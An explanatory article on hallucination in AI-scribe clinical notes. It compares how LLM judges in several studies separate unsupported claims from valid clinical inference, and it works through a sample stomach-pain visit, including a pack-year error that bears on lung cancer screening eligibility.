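# Hallucination in AI-generated clinical notes: telling unsupported claims from valid clinical inference

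## What is a SOAP note, and what can support a claim in one?

An AI scribe is software that records a medical visit, transcribes it and drafts the clinical note, which a clinician then reviews and signs. The draft is often a SOAP note, which has four parts: Subjective, Objective, Assessment and Plan. A claim is a single checkable assertion in the note. It is a hallucination if nothing in the visit states or justifies it, or if something in the visit contradicts it.

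Most of the difficulty is in deciding what "justifies" means. Clinicians have always reworded and interpreted what people say when writing notes. A patient's "water tablets" become "diuretics", and a cluster of complaints becomes a named disease. A clinical inference is a claim that nobody stated but that a clinician would draw from what people did say. AI scribes also produce such claims, and researchers use competing rules to decide which ones count as hallucinations. Every rule involves comparing the note with some source, so we first need to know how a note is produced and what each part is for.

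### From audio to signature

Commercial scribes differ in detail but share a sequence of stages, which Kuhn (2026) describes for clinicians in *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*. A phone, tablet or laptop records the voices and background noise in the room. Speech recognition software turns the recording into a transcript. Several wordings may fit the same sounds, and the software picks a probable one. Further processing labels each speaker as clinician, patient or someone else. A language model then writes the draft from the transcript and formatting instructions, adding likely text piece by piece. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* describes one such system, Note Buddy, which Singapore General Hospital built from speech recognition and OpenAI's GPT-4o. Commercial products can deliver a SOAP note about a minute after a 15-minute visit, according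 to a comparison that Coiera and Fraile-Navarro (2026) cite in *AI Scribes*.

Each stage receives only the output of the stage before it. If a doctor sees a swollen ankle but doesn't mention it, the transcript will omit it, as it will a patient's gesture. Overlapping voices and background noise cause missed words. Even when every word is transcribed, a wrong speaker label can turn a doctor's question into a patient's report, or a relative's illness into the patient's own. Kuhn adds that, at the drafting stage, the model may reverse a denial, overstate certainty or fill in a familiar clinical pattern, and that the result reads as smoothly as an accurate note. Clinicians can reduce the number of observations missing from the transcript by saying their findings aloud. *AI-Assisted Medical Documentation in a Multilingual Swiss Health Care System* describes a workflow in which the physician dictated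 examination details into the recording after the appointment.

Transcripts often contain errors. For *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025) played recordings of 14 simulated visits to five scribe platforms. They compared the transcripts from four of them with professional human transcriptions (the fifth produced only an edited summary). The transcripts averaged 13.9 errors per visit, counting only errors that could change the content of a note, and 19.5% of those errors reached the note. Many of the medication errors in the notes appeared to start in speech recognition. The tests took place in a quiet room with the phone about a foot from the laptop playing the audio, so error rates may well be higher in ordinary clinics. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, reports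 that the patient watchdog Healthwatch England found scribes mistranscribing drug names and diagnoses in everyday use.

In the last stage, the clinician reads the draft, corrects it and signs it, and is then responsible for its content. For Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people, CMS's *Complying with Medicare Signature Requirements* describes a handwritten signature as a mark of "knowledge, approval, acceptance, or obligation". LeadingAge's *CMS Clarifies Medicare Signature Requirements* summarises a July 2025 update that requires a clinician's signature to authenticate records that AI has transcribed. So a diagnosis that the software proposed becomes the clinician's own statement if nobody removes it before the note is signed.

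### What each part is for

The physician Larry Weed devised the SOAP format more than half a century ago. According to StatPearls, an online medical reference, the Subjective part holds what the patient or someone close to the patient reports, including the main complaint and its course, past illnesses, and family and social history. The Objective part holds what someone observed or measured, such as vital signs, examination findings and laboratory results. Stomach pain is a symptom and goes under Subjective, while tenderness when the doctor presses on the abdomen is a sign and goes under Objective. In the Assessment, the clinician combines the two into a diagnosis, or a list of possible diagnoses with the reasoning behind it. The Plan sets out tests, treatment, referrals and advice.

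*Novel Note Templates to Enhance Signal and Reduce Noise in Medical Documentation* illustrates the sequence with one patient. The patient reports a headache and trouble sleeping. The clinician finds normal vital signs and tender temples, concludes that stress and lack of sleep are the likely cause, and recommends a painkiller and a regular bedtime. Students often put material in the wrong section. One student in *Improving Medical Student Surgery Notes Through Near-Peer Targeted Education* wrote under the physical examination that a patient was "appearing fluid overloaded", which is a conclusion. The student had based it on the observation of pitting edema in the legs, which is swelling that stays dented after a finger presses on it.

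The support a claim needs depends on which part of the note it is in. A Subjective claim must report something that someone said. "Patient reports one glass of wine a night" is accurate if the patient said so, even if they drink three. An Objective claim must record something that someone saw, felt or measured. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that some notes of telephone consultations contained physical examination findings. In one of those consultations, the clinician said aloud that an examination was impossible.

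Assessments are harder to check, because a diagnosis can follow from the symptoms and findings even if nobody said it aloud. The Assessment also records the clinician's judgement, so a reader may want to know both whether the evidence supports the diagnosis and whether the clinician holds it. The Plan raises similar questions, because a guideline can make a blood test sensible even though nobody ordered one. Coiera and Fraile-Navarro point out that clinicians form and test hypotheses while writing notes. A scribe that drafts the Assessment may therefore supply a judgement before the clinician has finished making one.

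### Support and truth

Whether a claim is supported depends on the source it is checked against, not on whether it is true of the patient. In the table, that source is the transcript.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by the transcript | The patient says that she had her appendix out as a child, and she did. The note lists the operation. | The patient takes 10 mg of a drug but misremembers and says 20 mg, and the note has 20 mg. Or the doctor names one drug, the software transcribes another, and the wrong name goes into the note. |
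| Not supported by the transcript | Nothing in the recording reveals the patient's sex. The note has "woman", and the guess happens to be right. | The consultation took place by telephone. The note contains findings from a physical examination. |

An LLM judge, a language model instructed to check a note against its transcript, will pass the two errors at the top right because the note and the transcript agree. Catching them requires the audio, the patient's record or the memory of someone who was in the room. The case at the bottom left comes from Fox and colleagues, who found several notes that called the patient female from the first line when the consultation had not established the patient's sex. Some such guesses will be correct, but the clinician who signs the note cannot tell which ones by reading it.

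General research on language models makes the same distinction. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) explains that testing whether a statement is factual requires an outside authority, while testing for hallucination requires only the evidence the model was supposed to use.

### Entailment, contradiction and addition

A source can support a claim without containing its words. Computer scientists call this textual entailment. One text entails another if a person reading the first would typically conclude that the second is most probably true. For example, "I gave up cigarettes in my thirties" entails "former smoker". Entailment is directional, so "former smoker" does not entail the original sentence, because it omits when the patient stopped. Formal semantics uses a stricter definition, which requires the second text to be true in every circumstance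 where the first is true.

The looser definition allows a little doubt and relies on background knowledge. A physician reading a transcript has far more relevant knowledge than a layperson, but the definition doesn't specify whose reading counts. It also doesn't specify whether the test is what readers would conclude or what they would be justified in concluding, which matters because people jump to conclusions. A chain of likely inferences can also lead to a conclusion that isn't likely. A symptom may make a disease likely, and the disease may make a complication likely, but the chance of the complication given only the symptom may be no better than even.

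A claim that the source does not entail may contradict the source or add to it. Maynez and colleagues (2020) drew an early form of this distinction for machine-written summaries in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*. They called it an intrinsic hallucination when a summary misrepresents material in the document, and an extrinsic one when it adds material from outside. They did not count paraphrases or anything a reader could infer from the document as hallucinations. In *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, Ji and colleagues (2022) define an extrinsic hallucination as output that the source can neither support nor contradict. They stress that such output may be true and even useful as background.

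A statement that contradicts its source can also be true. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives the example of a source text that dates Google's founding to 2001 and a model that correctly answers 1998. That paper uses "extrinsic" for failures of the knowledge a model acquired in training, which differs from the meaning given earlier, so the plain words "contradiction" and "addition" are less ambiguous.

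Fox and colleagues found both contradictions and additions in clinical notes. In one consultation the patient reported inflamed knees and the examination found swelling and redness, but the note listed both as denied. A reviewer can confirm this contradiction by checking the transcript. Another note recorded that symptoms were affecting the patient's sleep, which nobody had mentioned in the consultation. To judge an addition like this, a reviewer has to decide what the source includes and whether the addition follows from anything in it.

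### What may count as the source

In *Beyond Literal Summarization*, Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026) check a note by extracting a list of facts from the transcript and a list of claims from the note, then classifying each claim by whether the facts support it. Facts from anywhere in the visit can count as support, so an allergy mentioned early on can support an entry in the Plan.

The transcript is the narrowest commonly used source and the easiest to apply consistently, since every reviewer can read the same text. But it contains speech recognition errors and lacks anything nobody said aloud.

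The patient's record is a second possible source of support. It may hold the patient's name, date of birth, medication list and earlier test results, and hospitals often connect a scribe to some of this. Fox and colleagues gave the three commercial scribes they tested no access to a record. In one consultation where the patient's name was inaudible, a scribe named the patient "Gemzar", which is a brand of chemotherapy. A connected record would have supplied the real name. A scribe in a working clinic also has the date of the visit, so it can legitimately turn "yesterday" into a calendar date. Because such claims may be supported even when the transcript doesn't contain them, Fox and colleagues also reported their results excluding invented identities and dates. Automated checkers can use the record too. In a study by Chung and colleagues, cited by Fox and colleagues, an AI checker with access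 to the record agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of the statements in generated summaries of hospital stays.

General medical knowledge is the third possible source of support for a claim, and the most contested. In one set-up, Vachhani and colleagues gave an LLM judge entries from SNOMED CT, a standard clinical terminology, from the diagnostic classification ICD-10 and from lists of drug names. References like these can establish that two names belong to one drug or that a group of symptoms fits a disease. They contain nothing about the individual patient, so they cannot establish that this patient takes the drug or that this doctor ordered the test. Medical knowledge can therefore support an inference only if the inference starts from a fact in the transcript or the record.

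### A sample visit

Vachhani and colleagues, who work for the software vendor Augnito, print one anonymised visit in their appendix, along with the note a language model wrote from it. The visit is ordinary and contains most of the situations that make notes hard to judge.

A man comes in with a burning pain in the middle of his upper stomach that he has had for about three weeks. It comes mostly after he eats, sometimes wakes him at night, and rises into his chest. Antacids help only briefly. He has some nausea but no vomiting, swallows normally, and has noticed no blood and no black or tarry stools. He may have lost a couple of pounds, which he attributes to avoiding food because eating makes the pain worse.

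The doctor sees in the chart that the patient takes ibuprofen for his knee. The patient confirms that he has taken 400 mg almost every day for about six months, not always with food. He drinks a glass of wine most evenings. He smoked for about fifteen years and quit about ten years ago. The chart also lists hypertension, for which he takes Zestril. His father had stomach problems, including ulcers. Penicillin gave the patient a rash years ago.

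The doctor then examines the abdomen and describes the findings aloud. The epigastric region, the upper middle of the abdomen, is tender when pressed. There is no guarding (tensing of the muscles against the hand) and no rigidity, bowel sounds are normal, and the doctor feels no masses.

When the patient asks whether it is serious, the doctor replies that they will need some tests: a urea breath test for *H. pylori* (a bacterium that can cause ulcers), a complete blood count to check for anaemia, and a comprehensive metabolic panel (a broad set of blood chemistry measurements). The doctor stops the ibuprofen for now and starts a proton pump inhibitor, which reduces stomach acid, to protect the stomach lining. The doctor also tells the patient to limit wine, eat smaller and more frequent meals, avoid spicy food and coffee, and not lie down straight after eating. He should return in four weeks,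 or sooner if things get worse.

Nobody mentions the patient's age or reads out a pulse or blood pressure. The doctor does not name a particular proton pump inhibitor, give a dose, or say what is causing the pain.

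## Which rules are used to tell inference from hallucination?

Researchers often use an LLM judge to find hallucinations in clinical notes, and the wording of its instructions determines which claims count as inference and which as hallucination. Published instructions differ mainly in how far a claim may go beyond what people said and in how the judge should treat claims when the evidence is incomplete. They range from rejecting every claim that no one stated to rejecting only claims that have no reasonable basis.

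### The literal rule

In *Beyond Literal Summarization*, Vachhani and colleagues compared two judges. The first applied a literal rule that counted anything "not directly stated in the conversation" as hallucinated. For the sample visit, this judge accepted the penicillin allergy and the tender epigastrium, which the note repeats almost word for word. It rejected "nausea without emesis" because "emesis" (vomiting) does not occur in the transcript, and "lisinopril" because the patient had used the brand name, Zestril.

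The published excerpt from the prompt doesn't mention synonyms, so a judge could have treated the absence of emesis as directly stated when a patient says he hasn't vomited. Some of the strictness therefore came from how the model interpreted its instructions.

*AgenticSum* (Piya and Beheshti, 2026) sets a stricter rule for its judge. The system drafts summaries of clinical documents, checks them and rewrites the parts that fail. A statement passes only if the source document makes it explicitly and unambiguously. The judge's prompt forbids using clinical knowledge, reasoning or common sense, guessing what the author meant, or accepting a statement because it is plausible. In the prompt's sample answer, "Patient has a history of diabetes" fails because the document never explicitly mentions diabetes.

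The test Piya and Beheshti call strict entailment is a literal rule. It is much narrower than ordinary textual entailment, which allows background knowledge. Under their definition, even "tachycardia" should fail when the document gives a heart rate of 120, because the reader has to know that tachycardia in an adult means a rate above 100.

The prohibitions are partly meant to prevent confirmation bias. A judge with medical knowledge may fill a gap in the evidence just as the model that wrote the summary did. In one example, the source described a patient who had been well until ten days earlier, a mass inside the skull, a lymph node that was probably enlarged, and a pathology result still to come. The summary turned this into a "10-year-old male" with metastatic disease and a benign tumour. AgenticSum flagged all three statements. A judge that accepted any clinically plausible claim might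 have missed the unsupported metastasis, since cancer often spreads to lymph nodes.

The literal rule is also practical, because a reviewer without medical training can apply much of it. But doctors often break it. For *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (2024), two final-year medical students marked unsupported facts in 100 summaries that doctors had written. The paper describes such facts as common in practice and usually not errors, since a doctor may know things that nobody documented or that appear elsewhere in the record. The rule does more damage when a system rewrites whatever the judge rejects, because valid inferences then disappear from the text. Vachhani and colleagues warn that training models against a literal rule could suppress reasoning that a clinical note needs.

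### The strict entailment rule

*Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions* (Fatehi, Ghaffari and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule that allows translation but not explanation. The researchers, from the US health services company Optum, wanted to know whether a small language model could write acceptable SOAP notes if an LLM judge checked every draft.

The judge passes a claim if the dialogue contains the same information or states something clinically equivalent. "Tachycardia" passes when the dialogue gives a heart rate of 120, and "elevated BP" passes when it gives a specific high reading. A negative claim such as "denies allergies" passes only if the dialogue contains an explicit denial. Placeholders such as "Not documented" always pass because they assert nothing about the patient.

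A claim fails if it is only clinically plausible, or if it introduces a diagnosis, medication or procedure that the dialogue doesn't mention. The prompt's example is "hypertension", which fails if the only evidence is a mention of blood pressure drugs. In the sample visit, the doctor mentions the hypertension listed in the chart, so the diagnosis passes. If the only evidence had been the patient saying he took Zestril, the note could have listed lisinopril but not hypertension.

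The distinction is sensible because a heart rate of 120 is tachycardia by definition, whereas taking lisinopril doesn't establish hypertension, since the patient may have heart failure and normal blood pressure. The rule keeps the model's explanation of a fact from passing as something the clinician said, but it also rejects diagnoses that hardly any clinician would dispute.

Another prompt sorts the claims that fail this check into four categories, only two of which lower the note's score.

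| Category | What it covers | Lowers the score? |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate data | Wrong values, misidentified concepts, invented findings, contradictions | Yes |
| Needs review | Claims the model cannot classify with confidence | Yes |
| Missing from transcript | Information nobody discussed, including reasonable assumptions | No |
| Clinical reasoning | Ordinary conclusions from the dialogue, including inferred diagnoses | No |

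A note's score is (*N* − *F*) / *N*, where *N* is the number of checked claims and *F* is the number that fail the entailment check and fall into a category that counts against the note. The note must score at least 0.90 to be accepted. Suppose a note has 20 claims and four fail: two are clinical reasoning, one is missing from the transcript, and one is an invented finding. Only one of these failures counts, so the note scores 19/20, or 0.95, and is accepted. If all four counted, it would score 16/20, or 0.80, which is below the threshold.

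The strict check therefore becomes fairly permissive when the system decides whether to accept or reject a note. The inferred hypertension would probably count as clinical reasoning, because that category's definition mentions inferring a diagnosis, so it would not lower the note's score. Fatehi and colleagues introduced the adjustment after looking at trial notes that had scored just below the threshold. Most of those notes contained no claims in the two categories that count against a note.

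The sorting prompt also rates every failed claim as critical, moderate or minor, and a single critical claim in any category blocks the note. An inferred diagnosis can therefore still block a note if it could lead to dangerous treatment. Notes must also pass separate checks for completeness and for consistency between sections.

The scheme has two weaknesses. First, two of its categories overlap. "Inaccurate data" includes any finding or event that the dialogue doesn't mention, and "missing from transcript" includes any information that the conversation doesn't mention. An invented symptom fits both, and whether it lowers the score depends on which category the model picks. Second, the prompt that extracts claims from the Plan leaves out generic items such as "monitor symptoms" and "educate the patient", so the judge never checks them. Yet under the note-writing prompt, such language counts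 as fabrication if nobody discussed it.

### Grades of support and severity

Abridge's *The Science of Confabulation Elimination* replaces the single pass mark with a scale. Michael Oberst, Davis Liang and Zack Lipton wrote the white paper for Abridge, a scribe vendor, which released it in August 2025. They grade each claim by its support in the transcript:

- **Directly supported:** the claim matches what people said, without meaningful changes or assumptions.
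- **Reasonable inference:** nobody stated the claim, but any other reading is highly unlikely, and most clinicians would confidently infer the same from the transcript alone.
- **Questionable inference:** the claim is plausible, but other readings are too, and most clinicians would not be confident in it.
- **Unmentioned:** nothing in the transcript states the claim or allows a reader to infer it.
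- **Contradiction:** the claim conflicts with something in the transcript.

Abridge separately rates the severity of unsupported claims. An error is major if it would probably harm the patient's care or has a real chance of causing substantial harm. It is moderate if it could plausibly affect care but is unlikely to do substantial harm, and minimal if it would make little or no difference. Abridge treats errors as more serious when they are hard to notice, such as a slightly wrong dose.

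A reasonable inference must meet one condition about the evidence and another about what most clinicians would think, so a diagnosis that most doctors would guess first still fails if a second diagnosis fits nearly as well. The restriction to the transcript matters because the treating doctor has also seen the patient and may be confident for reasons that nobody voiced. In practice, an annotator or a model has to estimate the majority view, and Abridge acknowledges that clinicians may disagree about whether an inference is reasonable. The white paper doesn't state which grades Abridge's detector treats as errors, although the wording suggests a line between reasonable and questionable inferences.

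### Diabetes from metformin, hypertension from blood pressure drugs

Abridge's example of a reasonable inference conflicts with Optum's example of an unsupported one. In Abridge's example, the conversation covers continuing the patient's metformin, a drug used mainly for type 2 diabetes, and monitoring HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over the past two or three months. Abridge accepts that the note includes "diabetes" even though nobody says the word. Under the rule that Fatehi and colleagues wrote, the diagnosis would be unsupported for the same reason as in the hypertension example, because the dialogue never names it.

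The evidence is stronger in the diabetes example than in the hypertension example. A drug and a matching blood test both point to diabetes, but only drugs point to hypertension, and doctors prescribe many blood pressure drugs for other conditions. A clinician applying Abridge's test might well reject hypertension for a patient who takes propranolol, which also prevents migraine. Optum's entailment check, however, rejects any diagnosis that nobody names, no matter how strong the evidence is.

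The case for Optum's position is that even the diabetes inference can be wrong. Doctors also monitor HbA1c in prediabetes and sometimes prescribe metformin for it, so the note could record a disease the patient doesn't have. The case for Abridge's position is that this will be uncommon, and that a note listing metformin without a reason is harder for the next clinician to use. A cautious system could write "metformin, indication not stated", which would satisfy both rules but would look odd to a doctor who has treated the patient's diabetes for ten years.

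In *CuraView*, Ye, He and colleagues (2026) check hospital discharge summaries against the patient's record and sort sentences into strongly supported, weakly supported, unsupported and contradicted. Only unsupported and contradicted sentences count as hallucinations. If the record shows long-term metformin but no diagnosis code for diabetes, they say that the claim "the patient has diabetes" may count as weakly supported. It would then not be a hallucination, but it would have a different label from a diagnosis that the record contains.

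### Hallucination as the last resort

The second judge in *Beyond Literal Summarization* uses a five-tier rule that allows clinical inference. Claims in the first three tiers count as supported. Tier 1 is direct statements, tier 2 is rewording, which includes paraphrases (2a) and brand or generic names for the same drug (2b), and tier 3 is clinical inference. Tier 4, which the paper calls "speculated overreach", and tier 5, contradiction, count as hallucinations.

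For every claim, the judge works through the same steps:

1. State the claim.
2. Search the facts from all four parts of the note for a direct mention, synonym, translation or paraphrase.
3. If there is one, mark the claim as supported and stop.
4. If not, ask whether the claim is a reasonable inference, a standard summary or a medical term for something stated. If so, mark it as supported and stop.
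5. Otherwise, mark it as hallucinated and give the specific reason.

This order places the burden of proof on the accusation that a claim is hallucinated. AgenticSum's rule places the burden on the claim, so a doubtful claim fails. Fox and colleagues also placed it on the accusation when they audited commercial scribes. They told two models to refute every suspected error they defensibly could, including claims that were defensible inferences or followed documentation conventions. They call this instruction strict, which can mislead anyone comparing studies, because being strict about accusations makes it lenient towards notes.

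The search across all four sections fixes a fault in the literal judge. The sample note's Plan proposes treating *H. pylori* without penicillin if the test is positive. The doctor never says this, but standard treatment includes amoxicillin, a penicillin, and the patient's penicillin allergy appears under Subjective. The literal judge failed to connect the allergy to the treatment and flagged the claim, while the inference-allowing judge accepted it.

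The same judge receives entries from medical vocabularies and drug lists. Vachhani and colleagues expect these to help it confirm even that a Plan entry is consistent with guidelines. But vocabularies such as SNOMED CT and ICD-10 are not treatment guidelines, so the judge presumably relies on what it learned in training to decide whether a plan follows a guideline.

To keep the rule from becoming too generous, the instructions list claims that the judge must always flag:

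- a specific drug, dose, frequency or duration with no equivalent among the facts
- a diagnosis that nobody stated and that the symptoms don't allow a clinician to infer
- a procedure or test that nobody mentioned
- any detail that contradicts a stated fact

The list conflicts with how Vachhani and colleagues apply the rule. They defend a note that orders an HbA1c test for a patient with classic symptoms of diabetes, arguing that guidelines support the test. But the list requires the judge to flag the test if nobody mentioned it. The five steps don't resolve the conflict, because a judge that considers the test a reasonable inference at step 4 stops there.

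There is also a gap between tiers 3 and 4. Tier 4 is for information with no inferential basis, so an inference with some basis, but not enough, has no tier. In the paper's example, a patient reports no family history, but the note records a family history of diabetes. That is a contradiction and belongs in tier 5, so the example doesn't help locate the boundary. Abridge would call the missing case a questionable inference. Under the five steps, the judge has to decide whether it is "reasonable", with no test beyond what a trained clinician would infer.

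The rule of accepting reasonable inferences avoids penalizing notes for doing what clinicians expect of them, and it avoids counting "lisinopril" as an error. The risk is that a judge following the rule has to rely heavily on plausibility, and language models tend to invent things that sound right. *Beyond Literal Summarization* itself warns that clinical plausibility is different from factual accuracy.

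### Six claims compared

The table applies the four rules to six claims. Five are about the sample visit, and Vachhani and colleagues published the literal and inference-allowing verdicts on them. The colorectal cancer claim is in their list of verdicts but not in the note they print. The sixth claim is Abridge's diabetes example, with Abridge's own verdict. The other verdicts in the table are based on the written criteria, and another reader might judge some of those claims differently.

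| Claim and what the visit contains | Literal rule | Strict entailment, then sorting | Graded support | Inference-allowing rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Nausea without emesis": the patient has nausea but no vomiting | Hallucination | Supported | Directly supported | Supported (2a) |
| "Diabetes": talk of metformin and HbA1c monitoring | Hallucination | Fails; probably clinical reasoning, so not counted | Reasonable inference | Supported (3) |
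| "Peptic ulcer disease": burning pain, daily ibuprofen, a test for *H. pylori* | Hallucination | Fails; probably clinical reasoning, so not counted | Questionable inference | Supported (3) |
| "Alert, in no acute distress": nobody describes the patient's general state | Hallucination | Fails; probably clinical reasoning, so not counted | Questionable inference or unmentioned | Supported (3) |
| "Consider GI referral if symptoms persist": the doctor mentions only a return visit | Hallucination | Fails; probably missing from transcript, so not counted | Unmentioned | Supported (3) |
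| "Family history of colorectal cancer": the father had stomach problems and ulcers | Hallucination | Fails; probably inaccurate data, so counted | Unmentioned | Hallucination (4) |

The literal rule gives all six claims the same verdict, so it doesn't distinguish a harmless change of vocabulary from an invented family history of cancer. The inference-allowing rule separates those two but gives every claim between them the same verdict. It treats "peptic ulcer disease" the same as "diabetes", although the patient's symptoms also fit acid reflux, which the note lists as another diagnosis. It also accepts "alert, in no acute distress". The instructions allow that phrase if the patient's vital signs are normal, and the published explanation refers to normal vital signs, but nobody reported any vital signs during the visit.

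Severity matters most in the last two rows. Neither the GI referral nor the family history has any support in the conversation, so both get the same grade on Abridge's scale. But an unrequested suggestion to consider a referral will probably do little harm, while a false family history of colorectal cancer could lead to unnecessary colonoscopies. Optum's sorting step also separates the two, as long as the model classifies the cancer claim as "inaccurate data" and not as "missing from transcript".

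### Two-way verdicts and graded support

Abridge argues that discussing hallucinations in black-and-white terms can mislead because many claims lie near the boundary of reasonable inference. Research outside medicine supports the point. *FaithBench* (2024), a collection of machine-written summaries for testing hallucination detectors, separates unwanted hallucinations from benign ones, which a reader would accept because common sense or world knowledge supports them. It also has a "questionable" category for cases that people may classify differently. Abridge instead calls an inference "questionable" if most clinicians would doubt it, so the label can apply even when clinicians all agree that the inference is doubtful.

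A yes/no label also doesn't always show which criterion the judge used. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, compared two criteria on 900 answers to general knowledge questions. Under the first, an answer is a hallucination if it contains anything that the reference answer doesn't support. Under the second, it is a hallucination only if it contradicts the reference or makes a false specific claim. A correct answer with an extra true detail is a hallucination only under the first criterion, yet researchers may use the same label for both. For most combinations of judge and answering model, switching the judge's instructions to the second criterion brought the labels closer to those of human annotators, who had also used it. Valjakka and colleagues don't object to checking summaries against their sources, since support is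 often the right criterion there.

Two-way verdicts are also useful, because someone must eventually decide whether to keep or change a claim, and a hallucination rate requires a decision about what to count. Even graded systems draw a line, as Ye and colleagues do below weak support. People may also agree that a claim is wrong but disagree about the kind of error. In *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025), three clinicians labeled each of 13,290 statements from hospital summaries as supported, not supported or not addressed by the patient's record. For single claims from machine-written summaries, agreement was 88.5% overall but 34.0% where at least one clinician had chosen "not supported". The second figure is lower partly because it excludes every claim that all three clinicians accepted. Still, merging "not supported" and "not addressed" raised agreement, so some of the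 disagreement was about which of those two labels to use.

The scribe vendor Suki combines the two approaches. In *Objectify, Don't Delete*, Gupta, Edakunni and colleagues (2026) had clinicians label sentences in 40 reference notes as benign or as one of four kinds of hallucination: fabrication, transformation, inference or misattribution. They then reduced the labels to yes or no and left out the benign cases. In eight cases the reviewers agreed with the LLM judge that there was a hallucination but disagreed about its type, and the yes/no score still counted these as agreements. Another 75 of the judge's hallucination flags remained false alarms. Most of these concerned accepted rewording in ordinary clinical summarising, such as writing "bilateral" where the speaker had used a plural, but a yes/no count would not show that.

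It is better to record a grade for every claim and convert the grades to yes/no verdicts afterwards, because nobody can recover the grades from a yes/no total. For example, a note might contain 40 claims, of which 30 are directly supported, five are reasonable inferences, three are questionable inferences, one is unmentioned and one is a contradiction. Counting everything below direct support as hallucination gives a rate of 25%. Accepting reasonable inferences lowers it to 12.5%, and accepting questionable ones as well lowers it to 5%. A hospital and a vendor that disagree about questionable inferences can each use the five counts to calculate the rate under its own rule.

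## When does a medical term or another drug name say the same thing?

Every rule except the literal one allows a note to replace a patient's words with medical terms if the meaning stays the same. The reviewer still has to decide which changes matter, which can be hard because an unfaithful rewording often sounds like ordinary medical language.

A more usable test is that a rewording is faithful if it adds no fact, drops no qualification and keeps the speaker's degree of certainty. A qualification is a word or phrase that limits a claim, such as "sometimes", "mostly" or "up to", so dropping it makes the claim broader than what the speaker said.

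Leaving out a detail is a different fault. "Former smoker" omits when the patient quit, but it is still true. Fatehi and colleagues' prompts check for the two faults separately. If the patient's blood pressure was 145/90, their entailment check accepts "elevated BP", but their completeness check marks the reading as missing. The next clinician can't tell from "elevated BP" how high the pressure was.

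### Terms that pass

The man in the sample visit has pain after he eats, and nausea without vomiting. The note calls the pain "postprandial" (after a meal) and uses "emesis" for vomiting. It also records that he denies dysphagia (trouble swallowing), hematemesis (vomiting blood), melena (black, tarry stools) and hematochezia (fresh blood in the stool). Nobody spoke these four terms, but he denied each symptom in lay words, so the terms add no new claims.

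"Retrosternal" is a less clear case. The man says the burning goes up into his chest, but in the note it radiates behind the breastbone, which is more specific. *Beyond Literal Summarization* counts this as a plain anatomical translation. Few clinicians would object, since a burning pain that rises from the middle of the upper abdomen usually travels behind the breastbone. But the patient never said which part of his chest he meant, and a doctor worried about the patient's heart might want to ask.

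### Fifteen years is not fifteen pack-years

The man says that he smoked for about fifteen years and quit about ten years ago. The note describes a "15 pack-year history". The two phrases share a number and look like the same fact, but a pack-year measures how much a person has smoked, not how long. In its dictionary entry *pack year*, the US National Cancer Institute gives the calculation:

pack-years = packs smoked per day × years of smoking

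Fifteen years of smoking equals 15 pack-years only at one pack a day. Nobody in the visit mentions how many cigarettes the patient smoked, so the pack-a-day rate implied by the note is unsupported.

Doctors use this number to decide who should be screened for lung cancer. USPSTF's *Final Recommendation Statement* (2021), from the independent panel that issues US screening advice, recommends a yearly low-dose CT scan for adults aged 50 to 80 who have a history of at least 20 pack-years and either still smoke or quit within the past 15 years. The note gives the man's age as 54, although nobody mentions it in the visit. If that is right, he meets the conditions on age and quitting, so his eligibility depends on how much he smoked.

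| Packs per day | Cigarettes per day | Pack-years over 15 years | Eligible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 7.5 | No |
| 1 (the note's assumption) | 20 | 15 | No |
| 1.5 | 30 | 22.5 | Yes |
| 2 | 40 | 30 | Yes |

He would reach the 20 pack-year threshold at one and a third packs, or about 27 cigarettes, a day. Near that rate, even the word "about" matters, because 15 years of smoking at 1.3 packs a day gives 19.5 pack-years and 16 years gives 20.8.

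Other US criteria also set the threshold at 20 pack-years. The American Cancer Society's *Lung Cancer* page lists it for people aged 50 to 80, with no limit on time since quitting. Medicare covers screening for people aged 50 to 77 with 20 pack-years who smoke or quit within the past 15 years, according to the American Lung Association's *USPSTF Lung Cancer Screening Recommendation Toolkit* (updated February 2026). Under the USPSTF criteria, the man has about five years before he passes the limit on time since quitting, so if the figure is wrong, he could miss the whole period in which he qualifies.

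Treating years as pack-years can also make someone look eligible for screening who isn't. A person who smoked half a pack a day for 25 years has 12.5 pack-years, but would be recorded as having 25. In the largest trial that USPSTF reviewed, screening reduced deaths from lung cancer by 20% (16% in a later analysis), but it also produces false alarms and exposes people to radiation.

An invented pack-year figure is arguably worse than a blank, because a blank at least gives someone a reason to ask, while a clinician or a program searching for patients eligible for lung cancer screening has no reason to question "15 pack-years" in the record. *Estimating Pack-Year Eligibility for Lung Cancer Screening* reports that electronic records usually capture whether a patient smokes, but that pack-years are often missing or inaccurate. In *Lung cancer screening completion rates and neighborhood disadvantage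 among primary care patients*, one health system's records lacked so much smoking data that the researchers could not determine how many patients were eligible.

A faithful note would read "smoked for about 15 years, amount not stated, quit about 10 years ago". Fatehi and colleagues' note-writing prompt should produce something close to this, because it instructs the model to copy exact quantities and not to round or paraphrase them. But much of a patient's history comes in words like "sometimes" and "most", which that instruction doesn't clearly cover.

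### Lost qualifications and lost hedges

The sample note changes several of these words.

| The patient's words | The note | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| The pain "sometimes wakes me up" | "frequently awakening him" | The frequency rises |
| Wine "most evenings" | "nightly" | The evenings without wine disappear |
| Ibuprofen with food "sometimes, but not always" | "often without food" | The note picks one reading of a vague answer |
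| "Maybe a couple pounds" lost | "approximately 2 lbs" lost | Doubt about whether he lost weight becomes doubt about how much |
| His father had "stomach problems, ulcers" | Family history of "peptic ulcer disease" | An uncertain memory becomes a diagnosis |
| A rash from penicillin "years ago" | "Allergic to penicillin" | The reaction and its date disappear |

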